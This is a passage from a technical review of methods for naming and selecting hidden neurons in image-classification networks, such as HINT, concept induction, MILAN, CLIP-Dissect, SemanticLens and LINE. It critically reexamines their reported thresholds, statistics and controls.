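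The result is a table with a row for every neuron and a column for every concept. Sorting a column gives the best neurons for that concept, which is guided selection. The sorted list has no natural cutoff. In one layer of Inception v3, another convolutional network, 711 of the 768 neurons scored above zero for "animal", 615 for "person" and 387 for "plant". Wang and colleagues take as many of the top neurons as they need, often ten or twenty.

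### Does the network contain the hierarchy?

Neuron 445 in a late layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, had the highest score for each of "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore". Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned general features of animals that its training labels don't include.

A less interesting explanation is that neuron 445 responds only to dogs. The four concepts are nested, so every photograph of a carnivore is also an example of the other three. Since ImageNet has many breeds of dog, a dog neuron could rank high at all four levels. Neuron 445 also ranks high for "bird", but a dog neuron might too, because it helps to rule birds out. Activation on mammals that aren't carnivores, such as rabbits, would be better evidence that the neuron responds to more than dogs.

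The classifiers for broad concepts worked well in late layers. Wang and colleagues measured them with the F1 score, which approaches 1 only if a classifier finds most of the examples and raises few false alarms. For "mammal", the score was 0.04 in an early layer of VGG-19 and about 0.8 in the late one. But a classifier with hundreds of inputs might also learn a made-up group of classes, such as huskies, teapots and trucks. If it learned such groups just as well, the high score for "mammal" would be weak evidence that the network arranges its classes as WordNet does.

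The results also depend on how the hierarchy groups concepts. In the late layer, the "mammal" classifier covered on average 76.4% of the relevant region in photographs of mammals, but only 8.8% in photographs of people. Biologists count people as mammals, but WordNet puts "person" in a separate branch, so training treated people as counterexamples. Someone who used HINT to find "mammal" neurons would therefore get neurons for a category that excludes people.

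### Finding birds with a tenth of the neurons

To test the selection, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on a few selected neurons and used them to locate objects. In the most direct comparison, they chose 20 neurons from the late layer of VGG-19 by Shapley value, 20 by the size of the classifier weights and 20 at random. They compared the regions that the classifiers marked for "whole" (WordNet's term for a complete object), "person", "animal" and "bird" to outlines drawn by people in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs. The neurons chosen by Shapley value located the objects better than either of the other sets.

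Classifier weights also depend on the concept labels, so the comparison with them is between two forms of guided selection. Only the random neurons show what guidance adds. The results on CUB include a random control too, with larger sets of neurons. Here the classifier was for "animal", and a photograph counted as correct if the predicted box and the annotators' box had an IoU above 50%:

| Neurons kept | VGG-16, selected | VGG-16, random | ResNet-50, selected | ResNet-50, random | Inception v3, selected | Inception v3, random |
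|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 4.7 | 49.0 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 65.2 | 58.4 | 67.1 | 35.9 | 55.8 | 34.2 |
| 40% | 61.3 | 60.5 | 77.3 | 68.6 | 52.8 | 48.1 |
| 80% | 64.8 | 61.5 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 53.0 |

Selected neurons did better than random ones in all twelve comparisons. The difference was largest for ResNet-50 with a tenth of its neurons, at more than 55 percentage points. It has to shrink as the share grows, because two sets that each contain 80% of a layer have most of their neurons in common. The table gives one result for each random set, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with other random sets, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 points.

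In VGG-16, accuracy was 66.6% when a tenth of the neurons were kept and 64.8% when four-fifths were. In ResNet-50, it rose from 60.2% to 80.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that only a few VGG-16 neurons are responsible for "animal", while in ResNet-50 most of the layer contributes. The random control casts doubt on the VGG-16 conclusion. If only a few neurons carried the information, 51 random ones would usually miss most of them, yet they located 56.2% of the birds. It seems more likely that many neurons in VGG-16 carry much the same information, and that a small set of them is enough.

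These are good results for networks that had never trained on CUB. The best earlier method that Wang and colleagues list did train on CUB, and it reached 69.3% with VGG-16 and 73.7% with ResNet-50.

However, the test concerns localization rather than the network's own decisions, because the researchers trained the "animal" classifier themselves and the network doesn't use it. A neuron that helps to locate birds may therefore be like neuron B and have no effect on any class score. The gradients in the first step come from the class score, but they only determine which positions serve as examples. Ablating the selected neurons and measuring the loss of accuracy on animal classes would test whether the network depends on them.

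Another experiment bears somewhat more directly on the network's decisions. Wang and colleagues altered 300 photographs of other things so that VGG-19 classified them as birds, then used the "bird" classifier to find the regions responsible. These regions mostly contained pointed shapes. A new classifier trained only on them located real birds with 64.3% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the original. The hidden-layer patterns that cause the misclassifications are therefore much like those that real birds produce. This evidence concerns patterns across the layer and doesn't single out any neuron.

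### The neuron shared by "bird" and "car"

HINT can also reveal neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. In VGG-19, neuron 199 ranked among the top neurons for both "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier responded to car wheels as well as birds. This suggests that neuron 199 is polysemantic and detects both concepts.

Wang and colleagues report from the activation maps that neuron 199 activates on the heads of birds and deactivates on the wheels of cars. Because the score ignores the direction of an effect, a neuron that is active on birds and inactive on cars can rank high for both concepts. Wang and colleagues still call it a detector of both, but a person who picked it to explain a "car" label would have a neuron that deactivates when a wheel appears. Reporting the direction of the effect beside the score would prevent this mistake.

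HINT also can't select neurons for a concept missing from its hierarchy, or for anything more specific than the network's classes. It can find neurons for "bird" but not for "red crown", the kind of concept an attribute table would list.

### Describing a neuron with a logical expression

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) use concept induction. They start from a neuron and look for a logical expression that is true of the images that activate it and false of those that don't. They trained ResNet50V2, a 50-layer network, to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets, with 86.5% validation accuracy. The photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset that lists the objects in each picture. They then studied a fully connected layer of 64 neurons near the output.

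For each neuron, they ran 1,370 images through the network and recorded the highest activation. Images that reached at least 80% of that maximum became the positive examples $P$, and images at 20% or below became the negative examples $N$. The knowledge base $K$ contains the objects in each image and a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Exact name matches link the objects to the classes, so an object listed as "door" connects to the class "door".

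A program called ECII then searches for an expression $E$ that separates the two sets, and ranks the candidates by coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{m \in N : K \not\models E(m)\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

The notation $K \models E(p)$ means that the knowledge base $K$ implies that expression $E$ is true of image $p$. Coverage is the share of images that the expression classifies correctly. An expression can be a single class or a combination, such as "shower stall and cistern", which is true only of images that contain both.

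Coverage is a weak guide when the positive set is small. Suppose 10 images activate a neuron strongly and 490 hardly activate it. An expression that is true of 8 positive images and 5 negative ones has a coverage of (8 + 485) / 500, or 0.986. An expression that is false of every image still has a coverage of 490 / 500, or 0.98. All the active neurons in this network got labels with a coverage above 0.96. One label, "paper towels and jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures that Dalal and colleagues collected with those search words activated the neuron.

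The choice among the top candidates can therefore be close to arbitrary. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also tested the second-ranked labels, and 14 of them passed. For neuron 7, "toothbrush and pipage" and "clamp lamp" both had a coverage of 0.991. New pictures for "toothbrush and pipage" activated the neuron 75.9% of the time, too rarely to pass, while those for "clamp lamp" activated it 95.1% of the time.

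The two million classes also offer less choice than one might expect, because an image connects to the hierarchy only through its annotated objects. Expressions can therefore separate images only by those objects and the broader classes above them. Most of the labels are names of ordinary objects, such as "night table" and "fire hydrant". ADE20K's own object list might have supplied nearly all of them, and running the search with that list alone would show how much the hierarchy adds.

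### From "cross_walk" to a test

Neuron 1, for instance, had a highest activation of 10.90, so its positive examples were images with an activation of at least 8.72 and its negative examples were those at or below 2.18. The top expression was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. At this stage the label is only a hypothesis, because it comes from the same images it describes.

To test the label "cross_walk", Dalal and colleagues downloaded 233 pictures for it from Google Images. They tested the neuron on 186 of them, and 165 (88.7%) activated it. This confirmed the label, because the threshold is 80%. Pictures for all the other labels activated the same neuron 28.9% of the time.

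The statistical test used the remaining 47 pictures, of which 43 activated the neuron. The median activation was 4.13, against 0 for pictures of other things. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the values in two groups, gave a probability below 0.00001 that a difference this large would arise by chance. Most of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate the neuron were computer-generated. Some pictures without a crosswalk did activate it, and many of these showed other parts of a road, so the neuron may respond to roads in general and not only to crosswalks.

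The 2023 version states that those 43 pictures reached 8.72, which is 80% of the maximum. The average over all 47 would then be at least 7.98, but the reported average is 4.17. The threshold seems to have been any activation above zero, because in the concept induction results for the other neurons, the median for pictures of other things is zero exactly when fewer than half of them count as activating the neuron. A confirmed label therefore seems to mean that at least 80% of its pictures activate the neuron at all, which is a much easier test than reaching 80% of the maximum.

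Even a neuron that passes easily can be a poor detector. Neuron 22, labeled "skyscraper", was activated by 99.4% of skyscraper pictures but also by 54.9% of other pictures. If one picture in ten shows a skyscraper, only about 17% of the pictures that activate this neuron contain one. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* that a label is unreliable if its neuron also responds to many other things.

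### Counting confirmed labels

Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other ways of naming the same neurons. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to match neurons to words, here from a list of 20,000 common English words. For the other method, they gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, lists of the objects in a neuron's positive images and in a few negative ones, and asked it to name what distinguished the two groups. They tested all three methods in the same way, using pictures from Google.

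Of the 64 neurons, 14 never activated. Concept induction produced confirmed labels for 20 neurons, CLIP-Dissect for 8 and GPT-4 for 27, but GPT-4 often gave several neurons the same label. If each label counts only once, concept induction has the most with 19, followed by GPT-4 with 14 and CLIP-Dissect with 5. Dalal and colleagues prefer this count because repeated labels add little new information.

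Their argument makes sense if the aim is a varied vocabulary, but less so if the aim is to describe as many neurons as possible. Several neurons in a layer may well respond to the same thing, and someone searching for "bathroom" neurons would want all of them. On the other hand, many of GPT-4's labels are names of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise, such as "Bathroom" and "Living Room". "Shower stall and cistern" is more useful than "Bathroom" for understanding how the network recognises a bathroom. Even the 14 distinct labels include some near-duplicates, such as "Street Scene" and "Urban Street Scene".

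The threshold matters as well. Dalal and colleagues call the 80% figure somewhat arbitrary, and their published percentages make it possible to try others. Each cell below gives the number of neurons that would pass, with the number of distinct labels in brackets:

| Pictures that must activate the neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 (23) | 10 (6) | 31 (15) |
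| 80% | 20 (19) | 8 (5) | 27 (14) |
| 90% | 12 (11) | 7 (5) | 20 (12) |

GPT-4 labels the most neurons at every threshold. Concept induction produces the largest number of distinct labels at 70% and 80%, but GPT-4 is ahead by one at 90%. That lead is fragile, because concept induction leads 13 to 11 on the smaller set of pictures kept for the statistical test.

The statistical test doesn't change the order much. Of the labels tested, 19 of the 20 from concept induction passed, as did all 8 from CLIP-Dissect and 25 of the 27 from GPT-4. One of the two GPT-4 failures looks like a misprint, since the printed probability is 0.164 but the test score of −2.4 would give 0.0164. Dalal and colleagues report that 19, 5 and 12 distinct labels passed, but their results for each neuron give 18, 5 and 14.

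Neither count measures how often a neuron responds to other things. Confirmed neurons activate for a larger share of their own label's pictures than of other pictures, by an average of 36 percentage points for concept induction, 40 for CLIP-Dissect and 43 for GPT-4. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the other pictures come from the same method's remaining labels and so differ between methods. Still, it gives no sign that the labels from formal logic are more precise. In the 2026 article, Dalal and colleagues also report a survey in which people found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than those from concept induction, though explanations written by humans did best.

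Concept induction does provide a record of its reasoning. Anyone can check which images satisfy an expression, whereas it is hard to inspect how GPT-4 gets from object lists to a label. How useful this record is depends on the user, and it doesn't make the label more accurate.

### Information spread over the layer

Some labels failed even though the layer as a whole contained the information. Concept induction labelled neuron 20 "fire hydrant", but 5.7% of fire hydrant pictures activated it, compared with 13.2% of other pictures. Dalal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all 64 neurons to recognise fire hydrants, and it was right for 92.5% of test pictures. The classifiers' average accuracy across all the concepts from concept induction was 91.5%, including concepts whose neurons had failed the test.

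A concept may be easy to read from the whole layer without having a neuron of its own. This fits HINT's results for ResNet-50, where accuracy kept rising as more neurons were added. In such networks, searching for the single best neuron for a concept can miss most of what the layer contains. HINT's ranked groups of neurons suit these networks better than a separate label for each neuron.

### A second set of scenes

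In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure with a different network (Inception v3) and a different collection of scene photographs (SUN2012). They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 of those also passed the statistical test. They compare the 32 with 19 for ADE20K, but the 19 were counted after the statistical test and the 32 before it. The like-for-like figures are 32 and 20 before the test, and 29 and 19 after it.

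The method therefore works on more than one dataset, and may work better on the second. But part of the increase comes from repetition, since the 32 neurons have only 24 distinct labels. Six neurons are labelled "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise. So the complaint about GPT-4's repeated labels applies here too, though less strongly. Another confirmed label is "broccoli and cheese", which seems odd for a scene classifier to detect. Perhaps the neuron responds to plates of food or to dining tables, and those two words happened to separate the images best.

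The thresholds are still a matter of choice. Dalal and colleagues called them ad hoc in 2023 and a best guess in 2026. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), which applies concept induction to networks that classify music, sets the response threshold at 60% of the highest activation and requires only half of a label's recordings to reach it. Counts of confirmed neurons are therefore hard to compare across studies.

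### Textures in farm photographs

The most recent study uses measurements instead of objects. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) examined what hidden neurons respond to in networks that classify photographs of crops, weeds and flowers. Earlier work had shown that such networks can often identify the class from a patch of 20 × 20 pixels that contains little or none of the plant. On one dataset of crops and weeds, accuracy on these patches was 91.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The new study used such patches to examine the neurons' responses.

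Dalal and colleagues described each patch of soil with 338 measurements, such as edge strength and texture coarseness, since a list of objects would be of no use for soil. They divided each measurement into intervals, so an expression might be that one texture measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150. Unlike a table of attributes, this domain knowledge requires no human labeling, because software computes it from the image.

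The choice of neurons, however, made no use of this knowledge. In each layer, Dalal and colleagues first discarded the quarter of neurons whose activations varied least. They then computed the correlation between each remaining neuron's activation and the network's confidence in its prediction:

$$r_n = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(A_n, C)}{\operatorname{sd}(A_n)\,\operatorname{sd}(C)}$$

Here $A_n$ is the neuron's average activation on an image and $C$ is the confidence for that image. The covariance in the numerator measures how far the two rise and fall together across images, and dividing by their standard deviations keeps the result between −1 and 1. They kept the 100 neurons with the strongest correlations, positive or negative, and then the 50 of those whose activations varied most. In conv5_3 of VGG-16, the selection reduced 512 neurons to 384, then 100, then 50.

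This is unguided selection, and the descriptions served only to explain neurons the procedure had already chosen. The filter also has two weaknesses. Confidence here means confidence in whichever class the network predicts, so a neuron that matters greatly to one class but not to the others may have a low correlation. Variance depends on the scale of a neuron's activations, so the last step favours neurons with large outputs even if later layers give them little weight. A comparison with 50 randomly chosen neurons would have shown whether the filter makes any difference.

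The four networks, three depths, five datasets and five patch positions produced 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. Concept induction found an expression for 77,027 of them, and 48,013 could be tested on images that had played no part in the search. To pass, a neuron had to be significantly more active on images that satisfied the expression, and the difference had to be large enough by a measure called Cliff's delta:

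$$\delta = P(a^+ > a^-) - P(a^+ < a^-)$$

where $a^+$ is the activation on a random image that satisfies the expression and $a^-$ the activation on one that doesn't. The minimum was 0.33, which, if there are no ties, means that the first image has the higher activation in about two-thirds of pairs. Of the tested pairs, 13,164 passed, or 27.4%. With a 5% significance level, chance could account for at most about 2,400 of these, so most of the associations are probably real. The test also rules out labels like "building", which passed the 80% rule in the ADE20K study although its neuron responded to almost as many other pictures.

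The share that passed was highest in the middle layers, at 40.2%, and fell to 12.0% in the deep ones. But Dalal and colleagues didn't test every family of measurements at every depth. They asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families suited which layers, and some of the most successful ones appear only in the middle:

| Measurements | Middle layers (%) | Middle to deep layers (%) | Deep layers (%) |
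|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 64.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Gabor filters (stripes at various angles and widths) | 60.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Tamura texture (coarseness, contrast, direction) | 55.2 | 46.6 | 33.6 |
| Chebyshev–Fourier (spatial frequencies) | 54.4 | 33.8 | 18.0 |
| Average over datasets and patches, all families | 40.2 | 26.9 | 12.0 |

The drop from 40.2% to 12.0% exaggerates the effect of depth because edges and Gabor filters raise the average for the middle layers. Depth still has some effect, since Tamura texture and the Chebyshev–Fourier measurements also pass less often in deeper layers.

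The layer in which a search will succeed depends largely on the choice of domain knowledge, so middle layers aren't easier to explain in general. Descriptions of texture match neurons in the middle of a network, while descriptions of objects or animals match later ones. HINT's "mammal" classifier improved steadily with depth, and the ADE20K study used a layer near the output because its labels were names of objects.

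Heavier reliance on the background also didn't mean a higher pass rate. Sugarcane photographs had the highest rate, 40.5%, although accuracy on patches was only 7.8 percentage points above guessing. Cassava photographs had the lowest rate, 19.2%, with accuracy on patches 13.6 points above guessing. Dalal and colleagues note that these associations don't establish which visual features influence the classification, and propose changing or removing those features to find out.

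## What can captions and image-text models add?

Network Dissection and concept induction can only use concepts that people or software have already marked in the images. Captions are easier to collect and aren't tied to a fixed list of labels. NIWT did worse with captions than with attributes, but it only used an average of the words in each caption. Other researchers have used captions to shape a network's neurons during training, or have named and searched the neurons of a trained network using models that learned from captions.

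### Training neurons to predict topics

In *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) trained a network to describe short videos and used the training captions to make its neurons easier to name. They had 1,970 YouTube clips with about 40 captions each. They joined each clip's captions into one document and ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. This gave 100 topics, one of which contains "dog", "tail" and "barking". Each clip then has a list $\mathbf{s}$ of 100 ones and zeros showing which topics occur in its captions.

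GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that stayed fixed throughout, first turns 28 frames of the clip into lists of numbers. A recurrent network then processes these lists in order, both forwards and backwards. It carries information from one frame to the next, so its neurons can represent actions such as dancing. Its output for frame $i$ is a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, and another recurrent network generates the caption from these vectors. The neurons that Dong and colleagues named are elements of $\mathbf{v}_i$, so none of them is a convolutional channel.

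The training loss for a video $x$ with human caption $y$ is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \left\lVert f\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{v}_i\right) - \mathbf{s} \right\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the network gives the human caption a high probability. In the second, $f$ is a small two-layer network that predicts the topics from the average of the $n$ frame vectors. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training favours neurons that help predict the topics as well as neurons that help with captions.

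To find a neuron for topic $i$, Dong and colleagues took each clip that contains the topic and looked for the neuron whose removal lowers the prediction most:

$$j_i^* = \arg\max_j \bigl([f(\mathbf{v})]_i - [f(\mathbf{v}_{\setminus j})]_i\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the average frame vector and $\mathbf{v}_{\setminus j}$ is the same vector with neuron $j$ set to zero. If the prediction for "dog" is 0.9 with all neurons, 0.3 without neuron 7 and 0.8 without neuron 12, the method picks neuron 7. This is guided selection by ablation, but the ablation measures the effect on $f$, which plays no part in writing captions, so a neuron that strongly affects the topic prediction may have very little effect on the caption.

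The topic loss didn't make the captions worse. BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with human captions, rose from 0.416 to 0.446, and METEOR, another caption score, rose from 0.295 to 0.297. The features also transferred fairly well. Dong and colleagues froze the recurrent network and trained a new classifier on top of it to recognise 11 actions, such as diving and horse riding. Accuracy was 91.13% with the topic loss and 88.50% without it. Training the whole recurrent network on the actions from scratch gave 90.13%, only eight fewer correct videos out of 800 than the frozen network with the topic loss.

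The best evidence that the named neurons affect captions comes from an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who took 20 clips with inaccurate captions and split each in half. For the first half, a person supplied the missing topic, such as "polar bear". The procedure raised the activations of the neurons for that topic, then adjusted the recurrent network so that it would produce the higher activations by itself. Captions for the second half became more accurate in 17 of the 20 clips, and the average scores over the test set didn't fall. However, the two halves of a clip usually look much alike, and the experiment didn't compare this procedure with raising the activations of other neurons.

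This approach also requires control over training. In a network trained without the topic loss, clips on one topic didn't produce the same sharp peaks at a few neurons. To explain a network that has already been trained, researchers have to find words for whatever its neurons respond to.

### Describing neurons in sentences

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a short description of each neuron. MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with everything masked except the regions of highest activation. Hernandez and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe what these regions had in common for 20,000 neurons in seven networks, then trained a captioning model on the roughly 60,000 descriptions they collected.

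The captioning model estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ for the set of regions $E$. A second model estimates $p(d)$, the probability of that description for any neuron at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. The second term counts against descriptions that would suit almost anything. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.10 for this neuron and 0.10 for neurons in general, while "splashes of water" has 0.08 and 0.001. The scores are −1.84 and −1.14, so the neuron gets the more specific description even though people are slightly more likely to say "objects".

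On networks left out of its training, MILAN agreed with the human descriptions better than Network Dissection did, scoring between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.21 to 0.25. But MILAN also makes a new kind of mistake. It called a neuron for brass instruments "noodle dishes" and a neuron for crowds "athletes", whereas Network Dissection can't name things that aren't in its images. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) also point out in *CoSy* that MILAN's dependence on its own set of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks.

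Once every neuron has a description, researchers can choose neurons by searching the descriptions for words. Hernandez and colleagues searched for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth" in networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, and checked the results by eye. They found 142 neurons for human faces, only about a third fewer than the 213 in networks trained on the original photographs. Some of the 142 seemed to respond mostly to women's faces or Asian faces. The experiment counted neurons without removing any, so it doesn't show how much the networks rely on them.

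Hernandez and colleagues tested the effect of removing neurons that respond to writing. They trained an 18-layer network on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the pictures. In the test pictures, the name was random and usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8% on these, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. Of the 1,024 neurons examined, 300 had captions containing "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers measured how much each of the 300 contributed to accuracy on ordinary validation pictures, then deleted them one by one, starting with the least useful. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points.

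As a control, they also deleted neurons in the same order from the whole network instead of the 300, and gained less than one point. The descriptions therefore supplied something that ablation scores alone did not. The gain of 4.9 points is slightly inflated, because the misleading pictures helped to determine when to stop deleting. When they were not used for that decision, the gain was 3.1 points. Even with the larger gain, the network recovered less than half of the accuracy it had lost because of the text.

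In another experiment, removing neurons with many adjectives in their descriptions damaged an ImageNet classifier faster than removing random neurons. Removing neurons whose descriptions combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes, did less damage than random removal. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that neurons for attributes are relatively important. But neurons with many adjectives are most common in early layers and the mixed ones in late layers, so the results may partly reflect differences between layers. Comparing each group with random neurons from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

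### Scoring words with CLIP

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each probe image, then finds the word whose scores across the images best match a neuron's activations. The method needs no human descriptions of neurons and no image labels, and the words can come from any list.

The calculation has three steps. First, CLIP turns every image and every word into a vector, and the product of the two vectors measures how well they match. Second, the network under study processes the same images, and the method records the neuron's average activation on each. Third, a similarity score compares the two sets of numbers. Take three images and the words "stripes" and "grass", with invented values:

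| Image | Neuron's activation | Match with "stripes" | Match with "grass" | Probability of "stripes" | Probability of "grass" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grass | 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Striped shirt | 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 |

The probabilities come from multiplying the matches by 10 and applying a softmax over the words. The weight $m_n(x)$ expresses how likely image $x$ is to be an example of what neuron $n$ responds to. Oikarinen and Weng use weights from 0.998 for the most activating image down to 0.97 for the hundredth, and zero for the rest. The fit of word $t$ to the neuron is

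$$F_n(t) = \prod_x \bigl[1 - m_n(x)\,(1 - p(t \mid x))\bigr]$$

For "stripes" this is (1 − 0.9 × 0.50) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.12) = 0.55 × 0.904, or about 0.50. For "grass" it is 0.55 × 0.296, or about 0.16. The lawn has no effect because its weight is zero. The final score compares this fit with the word's average fit over all neurons in the layer:

$$\text{sim}(t, n) = \log F_n(t) - \log \overline{F}(t)$$

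If the averages are 0.3 for "stripes" and 0.4 for "grass", the scores are 0.50 and −0.90, and the neuron is named "stripes". But if many other neurons in the layer also fit "stripes" and few fit "grass", the averages might be 0.45 and 0.10. The scores are then 0.10 and 0.49, and the same neuron is named "grass". The name depends partly on the other neurons in the layer. This helps to avoid naming every neuron "animal", but someone who searches the names for "stripes" would miss this neuron.

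Oikarinen and Weng tested the names mainly on the final layer, where the correct name for each neuron is its class name. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 95% of the final neurons of a ResNet-50. On a scene classifier, it correctly named 58% of the neurons it could be tested on, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Final neurons are an easy case because each is trained to detect a single named class. For 500 random neurons from various layers, people judged the description a good match 65.5% of the time on average. In the ADE20K comparison with concept induction, CLIP-Dissect had the fewest confirmed labels.

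It is much faster, however, naming the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 56 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection.

CLIP-Dissect can name a neuron's concept even when no probe image shows it. Using a set of small photographs that included no dogs, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 final-layer neurons that detect dog breeds. Network Dissection cannot do this, because a concept missing from the images always has zero overlap. The drawback is that even a name assigned with high confidence may have no example among the images.

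CLIP-Dissect also averages each activation map, so it loses track of where the neuron responds. Like NIWT, it could therefore name an open-water neuron after seabirds. Network Dissection avoids this mistake. Its score is also easy to check by looking at the outlines, but it is hard to tell why CLIP gives a word a match of 0.30 instead of 0.20.

A language model can supply the vocabulary. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, asked GPT-3 for features that distinguish each class, and used CLIP to match the answers to the image patches that activate a neuron. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 got the description "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado". Removing that neuron cut accuracy on the guacamole class by 84%. That is a large effect for one neuron, but it is a selected example.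 The description is little more than a definition of guacamole, because the vocabulary came from questions about the classes.

### Searching for neurons with a text query

These methods start from a neuron and look for a name. SemanticLens, from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, also works in the other direction, so a user can type a phrase and get back the neurons that fit it best. It collects about 30 image patches that activate a neuron strongly, passes them through a model like CLIP and averages the resulting vectors. This average, $\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_n$, is the neuron's position in the same space as the text. The best neuron for a query with vector $\mathbf{t}$ is

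$$n^* = \arg\max_n \bigl[\cos(\mathbf{t}, \boldsymbol{\vartheta}_n) - \cos(\mathbf{t}_0, \boldsymbol{\vartheta}_n)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{t}_0$ is the vector of an empty text. The subtraction also provides a minimum standard. If a neuron matches the query no better than it matches an empty text, it counts as having no match.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the query "person" returned one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. Dreyer and colleagues then computed how much each neuron contributed to particular predictions, and found that the network uses the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums. Combining the query with these contribution scores picks out neurons that match the query and affect the prediction of a class.

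A text query only finds concepts the user thinks to ask about, and the neurons it leaves unmatched can be at least as informative as the ones it returns. When Dreyer and colleagues examined the class "ox", they first compared its important neurons with a list of expected concepts, such as horns. Three neurons that matched nothing on the list responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. They then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox, and the network still included "ox" in its top five answers for more than half of them.

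### Revising names and using contrasts

All of these methods choose a name in a single pass. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model ten rounds to improve the name. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. In each round, the language model receives the names tried so far with their scores and proposes another. An image generator makes five pictures of the proposed name, and the neuron's average activation on them is its score. A last step produces a broader name based on the best three. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended at "weightlifting".

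About a quarter of the winning names were not in the starting vocabulary, which is good evidence that fixed lists leave out useful names. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect and with Describe-and-Dissect, which captions image crops and has a language model summarise the captions. The first measure, AUC, comes from the benchmark of Kopf and colleagues. It is the chance that the neuron responds more to a generated picture of its name than to an unrelated picture. The second is the correlation, over a whole set of real photographs, between the neuron's activation and how well an image-text model thinks the name fits. These are the averages for 100 neurons in each convolutional network:

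| Network | Trained on | AUC: LINE | AUC: CLIP-Dissect | AUC: Describe-and-Dissect | Correlation: LINE | Correlation: CLIP-Dissect | Correlation: Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-18 | scenes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
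| ResNet-50 | scenes | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.057 |

The AUC results favour LINE somewhat, because it selects names by the neuron's response to generated pictures and the benchmark uses the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The correlations avoid this problem, and by that measure LINE does best on the ImageNet networks but not on the scene networks. The correlations are very low for every method, so although the names describe what activates a neuron most strongly, they are a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary photographs.

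A more specific problem is that the most activating images often have several things in common. If a neuron responds to cartons and many of its top images show cats in cartons, a naming method may settle on "cat". Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address this by finding a contrasting image for each top image. The contrasting image is the one most similar to it, according to CLIP, among those that activate the neuron less than average. For a cat in a carton, it might be a cat on a sofa. If $\boldsymbol{\phi}^+$ and $\boldsymbol{\phi}^-$ are the CLIP vectors of the two images, each of length 1, the method subtracts what they share:

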